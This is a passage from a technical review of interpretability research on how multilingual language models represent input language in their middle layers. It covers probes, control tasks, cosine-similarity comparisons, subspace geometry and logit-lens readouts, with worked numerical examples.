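The two studies do agree that the language was harder to recover in the middle layers of mBERT and XLM-R. In these older models, a token's hidden state can also depend on the words after it.

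The designs differ in almost every respect:

| Model | Hidden state | Languages | Training examples per language | Classifier | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Final token | 5 | 5,000 | Linear | High, except in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Average | About 200 | 4,000 | Linear | Slightly below layer 1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average | 204 | 997 | Linear | Slightly below layer 1 |
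| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average | 204 | 200 | Nearest neighbours | Far below layer 1 |
| BLOOM-560M | One random token | Up to 46 | 80 | Linear | Fall from layer 5 to layer 14 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | Each token | 8 | About 16,000 | Non-linear | Rise |

Training stage explains the change within BLOOM-560M, since Riemenschneider and Frank used the same probe at every checkpoint. It doesn't explain the disagreement with the other studies, which all used finished models. If training always made the language hard to recover in the middle layers, it should be hard to recover in those models too.

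Size is also an unlikely explanation. Riemenschneider and Frank saw the same general trend in the larger BLOOM-7B1 and in a small model they trained themselves, and Qwen2.5-0.5B is about as small as BLOOM-560M. The rising curve in BLOOM-1.7B counts against an explanation specific to BLOOM.

That leaves the probe and the pooling, and both probably matter. A hidden state in BLOOM-560M has 1,024 numbers, so a probe trained on 80 examples of each language can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. Basirat's probe had about 200 times as many examples and could also learn non-linear rules. At step 1,000, 80 examples were enough, presumably because the language signal stood out more before the model had learned to put much else into its hidden states. The nearest-neighbour results from Qwen2.5-0.5B fit this explanation, because changing the classifier produced a large dip even though the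 model, the pooling and the test sentences stayed the same.

Pooling can make a big difference on its own. Suppose that the hidden states of two languages differ by 1 unit on average along the probe's direction, and that individual tokens scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$, the best possible accuracy after averaging $n$ independent tokens is

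$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

The score is 69% with one token and 99% with 20. The real gain would be smaller because tokens in the same sentence aren't independent, but a weak signal on each token could still produce a nearly perfect score for the sentence.

Kim and Lee's results show that a single token can also be enough. But their probe read the last token, which follows the rest of the sentence, and it only had to distinguish five languages. A random token might be a comma, or the second word of a sentence, with only one word before it.

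Training probes on a single finished checkpoint of BLOOM-560M could settle most of this. The probes would be trained on random tokens and on averages over tokens, with 80 and then 5,000 examples of each language. If the dip disappears with more examples, it was caused by too little data. If it disappears only with averaging, the signal is weak on each token but spread over many. If it remains after both changes, BLOOM does differ from Llama and Qwen. None of these studies ran that comparison.

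### Script, topic and the words themselves

A probe may score high by detecting something less abstract than the language, such as its script. In Martins and Dunn's test, Thai was the only language written in Thai script, and it scored between 0.99 and 1.00 at every layer. Hindi shares the Devanagari script with several other languages, and the probe often confused it with them, so its score stayed between 0.74 and 0.77. A probe that could detect only the script would also do perfectly on Thai and badly on Hindi.

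Script alone can't explain these scores, though. Spanish and Portuguese share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, yet both scored at least 0.93 throughout. Their close relatives Galician and Asturian scored at least 0.84. In Kim and Lee's study, Chinese should have been the easiest language to identify because it was the only one not written in the Latin alphabet, but it had the lowest average score in four of the six models.

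A probe could also use topic to identify a language. If most of the available text in a small language were religious, for example, the probe could do well on it by detecting religion. Translated sentences remove this problem because the topics are the same in every language. On such sentences, the linear probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 91.8 in the middle layer with 204 languages to choose from, so topic probably doesn't explain these high scores.

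Word identity is harder to rule out. The token for *maison* is nearly always French, and its input embedding may still be present in the residual stream. A language probe may therefore be detecting traces of individual words.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the original token from its hidden state, using English text and models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before getting worse again near the end.

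Rizwan and colleagues also compared sentences with their paraphrases and with distractors that used many of the same words but meant something else. Shared words could make a sentence closer to its distractor than to its paraphrase at any depth, although this happened less in later layers. So the middle layers still carry a good deal of information about words, even if it's hard to tell which word a hidden state came from.

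The language score in Llama 3.2 1B hardly falls in the layers where word identity is weakest. This is only weak evidence that the probe doesn't depend on recognising exact words, because identifying a language is much easier than identifying a word. Choosing one of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens takes up to 17 bits of information, while choosing one of 200 languages takes fewer than 8. A hidden state could lose the difference between *maison* and *chaise* and still clearly indicate that the text is French.

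In BLOOM-560M, however, the mid-depth dip in language accuracy was deepest at layer 14 of 24, or 58% of the way through. Rizwan and colleagues found word identity weakest in a similar region, about 40% to 60% of the way through a model. They didn't test BLOOM, but the match suggests that a probe given a single random token may rely partly on word identity. Word identity can't explain the whole curve, because the probe also did poorly in layer 1, and Rizwan and colleagues found word identity easiest to recover in the earliest layers.

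### Controls that would isolate language

The best-known check on a probe is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, introduced for properties such as parts of speech. Their worry was that a probe might simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, with no help from anything the model had worked out about grammar. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, building a control task takes two steps. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might become an adjective, and then relabels the whole text accordingly. A second probe learns these meaningless labels, and the difference between the scores is the probe's selectivity:

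$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes both label 97% of words correctly, but one scores 90% on the control task and the other 70%. The first has a selectivity of 7 points and the second has 27, so the second is much better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. They got slightly higher accuracy from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, but much higher selectivity from the second.

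Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. They argue that the best solution to a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a strange comparison for grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem. Its probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, although other tests suggested that this probe was unusually selective. The paper's explanation is that hidden states can preserve the identity of each word, which a probe can use to look up the word's random label.

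Low selectivity would be hard to interpret for language identification. Most words belong to one language, so the real task, like the control task, is close to looking up each word's label in a table.

A better approach is to design the control around a particular confound, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To check for this, the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focused on.

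The same idea would work for script. Suppose ten of 200 languages use Devanagari, and an experimenter trains a control probe after shuffling the language labels among the Devanagari sentences. The control probe can still learn that these sentences belong to one of ten languages, so it gets about 10% right. If the real probe gets 76% of Hindi sentences right, its selectivity for Hindi is 66 points. Thai is the only language in its script, so shuffling changes nothing and both probes get 100%. Hindi's 76% is therefore much better evidence than Thai's 100% that the model represents language as opposed to script.

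Testing the probe only on tokens that occur in several languages would control for word identity. For example, "pain" is a word in both English and French (where it means bread), and if it is a single token, it starts from the same vector in both. Any difference between the two hidden states at layer 20 must then come from the surrounding words. If the final token in Kim and Lee's study was always the same, they unintentionally ran this test, and the models passed it. Martins and Dunn's third experiment offers another version, because it puts the same string after either a Spanish or a Portuguese sentence.

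Another check is to test the probe only on words left out of its training set. It would pass if it had found a direction common to all French words, but not if it had only memorised a list of them.

Probing a copy of the model with random weights would also help. Such a model has learned nothing, but its residual stream still contains the original token vectors, so a probe might identify the language quite well. Only the part of the score above that baseline would reflect what training added. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to accuracy for assessing how easily the information can be extracted. It measures how briefly the correct labels can be encoded using the hidden states, and a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse result.

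Neither Kim and Lee nor Martins and Dunn report a control task. Their results are still good evidence that classifiers can recover language, or something closely tied to it, at every depth, but weaker evidence about exactly what the classifiers recover.

### What a high score can't show

A researcher fits the probe separately, after the model has been trained, so it can detect a pattern in the hidden states even if no later layer uses it.

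After 1,000 training steps, BLOOM-560M could generate little except punctuation, yet the probe identified languages well at every layer. In the early layers, the probe was much more accurate than it was after 400,000 steps. Judged by probe accuracy alone, the nearly untrained model would seem better at handling languages than the finished one.

Low accuracy doesn't show that a model has stopped using the information, either. At layer 14 of the fully trained BLOOM-560M, the probe has low accuracy, but later layers still recover the language. Those layers learned to do this over 400,000 training steps, whereas the probe was trained on only 80 examples of each language.

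Even when a model uses language information, it may not use the direction the probe found. Suppose a model stores script in one direction and language in another, and only the language direction affects its answer. If all the probe's Hindi sentences are in Devanagari and all its French ones are in the Latin alphabet, the probe can separate them perfectly by script alone. If the probe has found the script direction, erasing that direction would not change the answer, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use language information.

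## Distances between sentences: grouped by language or by meaning?

To test whether language or meaning is dominant, which a probe can't show, researchers measure distances between whole hidden states. For example, they check whether a French sentence lies closer to its Hindi translation than to an unrelated French sentence.

*Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* measures distances between sentences, as do Martins and Dunn, but the two studies draw opposite conclusions. Their measurements can both be right because they compare different things.

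### Cosine similarity and centring

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Hidden states from the same layer often share a large component, whatever the text is about, which makes every pair look similar. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a shared vector 3 units long and a vector of its own 1 unit long, all at right angles. Two sentences with nothing else in common then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Centring subtracts the average hidden state of all the sentences from each one, after which the similarity of these two would be about 0.

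Subtracting the average over all languages from each sentence's vector removes what all the sentences share but keeps the differences between languages. Subtracting the average for the sentence's own language (the language centroid) also removes any constant difference between languages. A finding that language makes little difference would then be partly a result of the method.

Even after centring, a similarity of 0.3 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Pairs that differ in both language and meaning provide one:

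$$\text{effect of meaning} = S_{\text{same meaning, different language}} - S_{\text{neither}}$$

$$\text{effect of language} = S_{\text{same language, different meaning}} - S_{\text{neither}}$$

Here $S$ is the average similarity for that kind of pair.

### Ng's 64 sentences

Ng took one sentence on each of eight topics, such as photosynthesis, contract law and relay races, in eight languages: English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. The 64 sentences form 2,016 pairs. Of these, 224 share only a meaning, 224 share only a language, and 1,568 share neither. He ran the sentences through four models (Qwen3.5-27B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B) and compared the hidden states at every layer.

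In all four models, broadly, sentences in the same language were the most alike in the early layers, translations of the same sentence were the most alike in the middle layers, and the languages separated again near the end. Ng estimates that each model needs about 15 layers to turn its internal states back into words, regardless of its depth. Taken literally, this means the languages would start to separate again around layer 21 of the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B, which is still one of its middle layers.

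He also plotted the sentences using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out the most. The 64 points formed eight groups, by language in the early layers, by topic in the middle and by language again at the end. But the plot has only two dimensions, so it would not show a smaller difference between languages along a third direction.

For Qwen3.5-27B, the March 2026 draft reports a baseline of 0.829, compared with 0.902 for pairs that share only their meaning and 0.891 for pairs that share only their language. Sharing meaning therefore adds 0.073 to the baseline, and sharing language adds 0.062. The effect of language is only 0.011 smaller, which doesn't fit well with Ng's statement that language identity has "almost vanished" in the middle layers.

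There is also something odd about these figures. The draft describes them as centred, but centred similarities should be much lower. If $x_1, \dots, x_{64}$ are the hidden states after subtracting their average, they add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big|\sum_i x_i\Big|^2 = \sum_i |x_i|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} x_i \cdot x_j$$

If all the vectors have about the same length, dividing by the square of that length gives $0 = 64 + 2 \times 2{,}016 \times \bar{S}$, where $\bar{S}$ is the average similarity over all pairs, so $\bar{S}$ is −1/63, or about −0.016. The weighted average of the draft's three figures is 0.844. Vectors of different lengths could raise the average somewhat, but an average of 0.844 would require an extreme case, such as one sentence lying far from the other 63.

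The most likely explanation is that these similarities are from before centring, or that Ng subtracted some other average. The post's plots for a different experiment, which compares English, Python and mathematical notation, include clearly negative values, as expected after centring.

If the figures are uncentred, we can estimate what centring would have done. Suppose that each hidden state is a sum of four parts at right angles to each other: one shared by all the sentences, one for meaning, one for language and a remainder. The three averages then imply that the shared part accounts for 82.9% of the squared length, meaning for 7.3%, language for 6.2% and the remainder for 3.6%. Centring would remove the shared part. Meaning would then account for about 43% of what is left and language for 36%, which is almost as much.

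That doesn't necessarily describe the middle layers, though. The draft gives no range of layers for its three averages. If they cover all 64 layers, they include the early and late ones, where language matters most, and the effect in the middle layers alone could be much smaller. Ng has since revised the post, adding a fifth model, and now claims that a shared language adds almost nothing to similarity in the middle layers. The draft's averages don't support a claim that strong, but they could be consistent with it if the 0.062 comes mostly from the early and late layers.

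Some of the translations share words or characters, which could make them look similar for reasons that have little to do with meaning. The English and French sentences about photosynthesis both contain "glucose", and the Chinese and Japanese versions share the characters for "chemistry". The French sentences are also written without accents, so the model may have split them into different tokens from those of normal French. None of this explains why a Hindi sentence should resemble its Japanese translation, so the general pattern is probably real. But when the gap is only 0.011, these details could change which effect is larger.

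The experiment with code and notation gives a less clear result. Ng expressed 12 ideas, such as kinetic energy and compound interest, in English, Python and LaTeX. In the first ten layers, similarity between texts in the same format peaked above 0.6, while similarity between texts about the same idea in different formats was below −0.2. The two measures crossed at around layer 25. Texts about the same idea were only slightly more similar than texts in the same format, and only between about layers 27 and 33. In most of the other middle layers, format mattered at least as much as meaning, although Ng argues that the model erases the difference between formats.

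### What Martins and Dunn's distances compare

Martins and Dunn used far more text, but fewer languages and a smaller model. In their first experiment, they ran 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. They standardised the mean-pooled hidden states separately at each layer, calculated a centroid for each language, and found which centroid was nearest to each sentence by cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity).

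At layer 8, halfway through the model, 99.7% of the Portuguese sentences, 99.1% of the French sentences and 98.4% of the Spanish sentences were nearest to the centroid of their own language. The Spanish figure was the lowest for any language in the middle layers. The experiment also worked on transcripts of TED talks, where the lowest figure in the middle layers was 95.9%, for French at layer 7, so the results don't depend on the stock phrases of parliamentary debate.

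Martins and Dunn conclude that linguistic information dominates over content in every layer. The calculation they set out compares each sentence only with the three centroids, never with its translation. In one passage, however, they describe the resulting score as the share of Portuguese sentences that are closer to other Portuguese sentences than to their own translations. That share would be good evidence of dominance, but the calculation doesn't measure it.

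Averaging removes most of the content from a centroid. Each of the three centroids averages the same 400,000 meanings, so any difference between them must come from language or from the translators' systematic habits. The score therefore shows whether each sentence lies on the correct side of a difference between languages. The method is in effect another simple classifier, with the centroids in place of trained weights. Calculating the centroids requires knowing each sentence's language, although Martins and Dunn call the method unsupervised.

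### How both results can be true

This example uses invented numbers to show how a model could produce both results. Suppose hidden states have 1,000 dimensions and the content of each sentence is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. French and Hindi differ only along one direction, $u$. French adds $+0.2u$ to the content and Hindi adds $-0.2u$, so the languages are 0.4 apart.

The squared length of a hidden state is about $1^2 + 0.2^2 = 1.04$, of which language contributes 0.04. Language therefore accounts for 3.8% of the variance, and content for the rest.

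The languages are still easy to tell apart. The content is spread over 1,000 dimensions, so its component along $u$ is small, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$. The French sentences lie around +0.2 along $u$ and the Hindi sentences around −0.2. A classifier that divides them at zero makes a mistake only if the content's component along $u$ is more than six standard deviations from its average, which happens less than once in a billion sentences.

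For a typical French sentence, the similarities and distances are:

| Compared with | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Its Hindi translation | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Another French sentence | 0.04 | 1.41 |
| An unrelated Hindi sentence | −0.04 | 1.47 |
| The French centroid | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| The Hindi centroid | −0.20 | 1.08 |

Meaning would dominate under Ng's method, with an effect of 0.96 compared with 0.08 for language. Under Martins and Dunn's method, practically every sentence would be nearest to the centroid of its own language. Both results would correctly describe the same hidden states. Almost no French sentences would be closer to a random French sentence than to their own translation.

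How small could the language difference be in Llama 3.2 1B? Suppose that content spreads evenly over $n$ directions, including the one that separates two languages. For a nearest-centroid score equal to the share of a normal distribution below $z$ standard deviations, the share of the variance due to language is

$$\frac{z^2}{z^2 + n}$$

The lowest score at layer 8 was 98.4%, which corresponds to $z \approx 2.14$. If content were spread evenly over all 2,048 dimensions of Llama 3.2 1B, that score would be possible with language making up only 0.2% of the variance. Real hidden states are less evenly spread, but with content in just 50 directions, language's share would still be only 8%. It would reach half only if content fit into about five directions.

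These percentages are rough, partly because the test had three languages instead of two. The real share could be much larger, since a model in which language dominated would also score close to 100%. A high nearest-centroid score therefore shows that the languages are separable, but it is almost no evidence about whether language outweighs meaning. A low score would have been more informative, because it would have ruled out a large, consistent difference between the languages.

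Martins and Dunn's sentences would be ideal for testing whether language or meaning dominates, because each comes with two translations. It would be enough to measure how often a Spanish sentence is closer at layer 8 to its Portuguese translation than to unrelated Spanish sentences. The nearest-neighbour classifier that Lopo and colleagues applied to Qwen2.5-0.5B comes closer to such a test because it compares individual sentences. It still scored far above chance in the middle layer, so language seems to considerably influence which sentences lie close together in that small model. Meaning may dominate in a model with 27 billion parameters and language in one with a billion, but nobody in this dispute has made the same comparison in both.

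### Ambiguous strings

In their second experiment, Martins and Dunn collected about 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, mostly by adapting sentences from news sites, and had native speakers of each language check them. They wanted to know whether the model would place these strings between the two languages or closer to one. They also made unambiguous versions by adding a Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before the string. For every version, they found the nearest of the three centroids from the parliamentary text.

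In most layers the ambiguous strings lay between the Portuguese and Spanish clusters, but the nearest centroid changed repeatedly with depth:

| Layer | Ambiguous strings nearest to Portuguese / Spanish / French | Strings with a Portuguese opening nearest to Portuguese / Spanish / French |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85% / 15% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 4 | 17% / 83% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 8 | 77% / 23% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
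| 10 | 8% / 90% / 1% | 38% / 0% / 62% |
| 12 | 20% / 80% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 15 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| 16 | 0% / 32% / 68% | 3% / 0% / 97% |

Martins and Dunn conclude that the model tends to treat ambiguous strings as Spanish, especially in later layers. The results for strings with a Portuguese opening give some reason to doubt this. At layer 10, 62% of these strings were nearest to the French centroid, and at layers 14 to 16, 97% to 100% were. At layer 15, all the strings with a Spanish opening were also nearest to the French centroid.

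The Portuguese test strings probably scored as French because they differ from parliamentary speeches in length or style, and this difference happens to point towards the French centroid. The nearest-centroid method always picks one of the three languages, even if the distance mainly reflects something else. The model presumably still distinguished Portuguese from French, since at layer 15 the same method assigned 99.7% of the Portuguese parliamentary sentences to the right language, and a trained classifier also identified Portuguese well.

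In five of the eight middle layers (5, 6, 7, 8 and 12), the method correctly classified all the strings with a Portuguese opening and nearly all those with a Spanish opening. The ambiguous strings leaned towards Spanish in four of those layers and towards Portuguese in layer 8. This is some evidence of a preference for Spanish, but the preference is not very stable.

### The same words in a different context

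The third experiment is better evidence that the middle layers represent the input's language, not only its individual words. Martins and Dunn compared each ambiguous string on its own with the same string after a sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French. They averaged over only the string's tokens, which were identical in every version, so any change in the average must have come from the added sentence.

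The strings did move, most of all towards French, and the movement towards French was much smaller in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Martins and Dunn think the movement was small there because those layers already clearly identify the string as not French. A simpler explanation for the first layer is that the model has had only one chance to copy anything from the context. Either way, the large movement in the middle layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model discards information about language there.

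Some of the movement may not be related to language, since adding any sentence also changes the context in other ways. To check this, Martins and Dunn picked out the 100 dimensions at each layer that were most informative about which of the three languages a sentence was in. In several early and middle layers, the movement caused by Portuguese and French openings was concentrated in those dimensions, but the movement caused by Spanish openings was not.

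They take this difference, and the larger overall movement after a Portuguese opening, as further evidence that the strings start out close to Spanish. But in their published examples, the Spanish and French openings both mean "There's no way out", while the Portuguese one means "I informed him about this yesterday". The strings could have moved further after the Portuguese sentence because of its meaning. Translating one opening into all three languages, and repeating the test with many openings, would distinguish between the two explanations.

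### Languages as shifted copies

The idea that the vectors for different languages share a structure but lie in different places predates this dispute. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied XLM-R, a 12-layer model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they collected about 262,000 token vectors at every layer, calculated their average, and found the main directions in which the vectors varied around it. Capturing most of the variation in a language took a median of 335 directions out of a possible 768.

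They tested these directions by restricting the model's hidden states to part of their space. When they projected the hidden states onto the directions of the text's own language, the model predicted missing words almost as well as before. Predictions became much worse when they used another language's directions, centred on that language's average. But when they centred those same directions on the average of the text's own language, the middle layers worked almost normally again, so the languages varied in similar directions around different averages.

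Chang and colleagues also measured how far apart these sets of directions were. At layer 8, the difference between Spanish and Chinese was equivalent to rotating a language's own directions by only about two degrees, even though the two languages look very different in writing. From layer 6 to layer 11, the average difference between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

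The differences between languages' average hidden states affected which words the model predicted. Chang and colleagues took text in one language, subtracted that language's average from the hidden states and added another's. This made the model predict more words from the second language. The effect was largest when they also projected the states onto the second language's subspace, which raised the share of predicted tokens from that language's vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowered the share from the original language's from 75% to 21%. (The 10% before the change is due to tokens that the languages share.) These figures are averages over experiments that changed one layer at a time, at all depths, so they don't show how strong the effect is in the middle layers alone.

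The worked example simplifies this geometry to two languages with the same arrangement of content, shifted apart by a constant amount. Chang and colleagues also found that the directions separating languages stayed fairly constant through the middle layers, so a plot made with the directions from layer 8 looked much the same at layers 5, 7 and 9. In those layers, languages clustered loosely by family. In the earlier layers and the last one, they clustered more by script, which fits with those layers being closer to the written words. Other directions encoded a token's position or part of speech in the same way across languages.

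A constant shift would also fit with the experiment that led Ng to study the middle layers. He ran a block of layers twice, a method he calls "Repeat Your Self". *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* argues that this works because the middle layers don't depend on language. A middle layer receives hidden states in much the same format as those it produces, so the model can run the block again on its own output. Early and late layers change the format, so on a second pass they would receive hidden states in a format they had never learned to handle.

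Others have tried the method on small models. *One Layer, +12%*, a hobbyist's blog post about 667 configurations, reports a gain from repeating a single layer. This evidence is informal, and better performance can't show whether the model has discarded the input language. Repeating a block of layers requires the format of the representations to be stable across the block, but that format can include the input language. For example, if a French sentence's representation has the same small French-specific shift when it enters layer 30 and when it leaves layer 40, the model can run those layers again without losing the information that the input was French.

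## Reading the middle layers through the model's own vocabulary

Distances show which hidden states lie close together, but not which words those states would produce. Researchers find those words with the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Much of the evidence that language models "think in English" comes from this method.

### From a hidden state to a word

A model's output step begins by normalising the last layer's hidden state, which rescales it to a standard length. The matrix that turns the result, $\hat h$, into scores is the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row, $u_t$, for each token $t$, and the function that turns the scores into probabilities is the softmax:

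$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \hat h), \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{\,u_t \cdot \hat h}}{\sum_s e^{\,u_s \cdot \hat h}}$$

A token gets a high score if its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state.

The logit lens runs the same calculation on a hidden state from an earlier layer, which is possible because hidden states have the same number of dimensions throughout the model. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the last hidden state of a model with $m$ layers is $h_m = h_j + a_{j+1} + \dots + a_m$, where $a_k$ is whatever layer $k$ adds. Ignoring normalisation, the final score of a token is therefore

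$$u_t \cdot h_m = u_t \cdot h_j + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} u_t \cdot a_k$$

The logit lens at layer $j$ keeps the first term and drops the sum. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

Training fits $W_U$ to the last layer's hidden states, so the first term may not be meaningful by itself. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that the readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, so it uses only the last ten layers.

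The softmax also exaggerates small differences between scores. A token that scores 3 points more than another gets about 20 times its probability, since $e^3 \approx 20$. An English word can therefore get 95% of the probability even when it scores only modestly higher than its translation.

### From words to languages

The logit lens assigns probabilities to tokens, and many tokens belong to several languages. Wendler and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by writing prompts with one obvious answer and comparing the probabilities of that answer's translations. They mostly used Chinese because Llama-2's vocabulary has single tokens for many Chinese words and their English translations.

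The score for a language is the total probability of all the tokens that could begin the answer in that language:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} p(t)$$

If the answer is "flower", the English score includes the probabilities of "flower", "flow", "fl" and "f", with or without a space in front. The Chinese score includes the token 花 and the first of the three bytes that encode the character. The team discarded German, French and Russian words, such as "photographier", that start with the same token as their English translation.

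These scores don't have to add up to 100%. If "flower" gets 60% and 花 gets 10%, the other 30% goes to the rest of the vocabulary, including English synonyms like "blossom" that the English score leaves out.

Other studies calculate the scores differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a word, because many Japanese words take more than one. This can make a language look weaker just because its words are split into more tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a one-token word scores 0.80 and a three-token word scores 0.51. *LinguaMap* instead joins the decoded tokens into whole words and runs an ordinary language identifier on them.

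### "Fleur" on its way to Chinese

In the first half of the smallest Llama-2's 32 layers, the logit lens gives no sensible answer to the "fleur" prompt. Then "flower" becomes the most likely token, and near the end 花 replaces it.

Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern on average over 353 prompts that translate German, French or Russian words into Chinese. In the 80-layer version of Llama-2, they distinguished three phases:

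| Layers | Spread of the predictions (entropy) | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

The entropy would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so in the first 40 layers the lens is close to guessing at random. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state $h$ lines up with the vocabulary in general:

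$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over pairs of tokens}}$$

A typical token's own row would score 100%. A score of 20% means that most of the hidden state has little to do with choosing the next word.

This model's middle layers are layers 21 to 60, so the English phase covers only the second half of them and continues into the late layers. From layers 21 to 40, the logit lens provides no evidence about language either way.

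The English phase also appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word, when the answer was in German, French or Russian, and in another model, Mistral-7B. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. For Chinese words, the Chinese score rose alongside the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this is because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Their Estonian results make this explanation less convincing. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, but when the model was repeating words, the Estonian score also overtook the English one in the intermediate layers.

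### Why French may still be there

In all the translation tests, the answer in the input language had practically no probability at any layer. The hidden state could still have clearly recorded that the original word was French when "flower" appeared, because the logit lens ranks candidates for the next token, and "fleur" is a bad candidate when the prompt asks for Chinese.

French input could even affect the scores without showing up in the readout. Suppose it raises the score of every French word by 1, so that "fleur" is 11 points behind "flower" instead of 12. The probability of "fleur" rises from about 0.0006% to 0.0017%, too small a change to notice on a plot. But a classifier trained on the scores could easily identify the language from the shift across thousands of French words.

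In Llama-2, the rows of $W_U$ span every dimension of the hidden state, so the full list of 32,000 scores determines the whole normalised hidden state, including anything it contains about French. Researchers lose that information only when they look at just the most likely words.

An English readout thus shows which words a hidden state points towards most strongly, not that the input language has gone.

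### Concepts near English, or English itself?

Researchers also disagree about whether the English readout shows that the model works in English. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because Llama-2 was trained mostly on English text. Others argue that the model does work in English, selecting the English word first and then translating it.

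A small example with invented numbers shows why the readout alone can't decide between them. Give each vector two components, one for the concept of a flower and one for language, where positive means Chinese and negative means English. Let the row for "flower" be $(5, -3)$ and the row for 花 be $(3, 3)$. The English word has the larger concept component, as Wendler and colleagues suggest. Considering only these two words, three possible hidden states give:

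| Hidden state | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Readout |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| $(2,\ 0.2)$ | 9.4 | 6.6 | 94% "flower" |
| $(2,\ -1)$ | 13 | 3 | Over 99% "flower" |
| $(2,\ 1.5)$ | 5.5 | 10.5 | 99% 花 |

The first state leans slightly towards Chinese, but the logit lens decodes it as English because of its concept component. The second state actually leans towards English. Both produce "flower" as the top word, and the late layers could turn either into the third state by adding to its language component.

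English words with two meanings could help distinguish the accounts. English uses "bat" for both the animal and the sports equipment, while French has separate words (*chauve-souris* and *batte*), as does German. A model that translates from French to German by way of the English word should sometimes confuse the two meanings, while a model that works with concepts that merely lie near English words should have no particular trouble with them.

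Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the rival view in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They thought prompts with one-word answers might be misleading, so they had four models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English equivalent appeared before *du* or *le*.

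The same was broadly true of the 720 sentences each model wrote. Nouns and verbs often had an English stage, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions and articles rarely did. In Mandarin, 71% of words had an English stage in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four.

That makes it unlikely that the English phase is an artefact of one-word prompts, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Nouns and verbs would also produce English readouts if the middle layers held concepts that lie near English words. Articles have much less meaning, and *du* has no single-word English equivalent, so there may be no English word nearby.

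The boat sentence also shows why French must still matter while the readout is English. The noun after *Le* has to be masculine, so *soleil* fits and *lune* (moon) doesn't, but "sun" and "moon" have no gender in English. Either French grammar already influences the choice of "sun", or a later layer has to use gender to rule out nouns that don't fit.

Schut and colleagues also found that they could steer a model towards a topic more effectively with a vector calculated from English text than with one from the language the model was writing in. They argue that in a universal space the source language wouldn't matter. The steering result is better evidence than the readouts because it involves changing the model's hidden states. But English vectors might also work better because the model has seen far more English text and learned topics more precisely from it.

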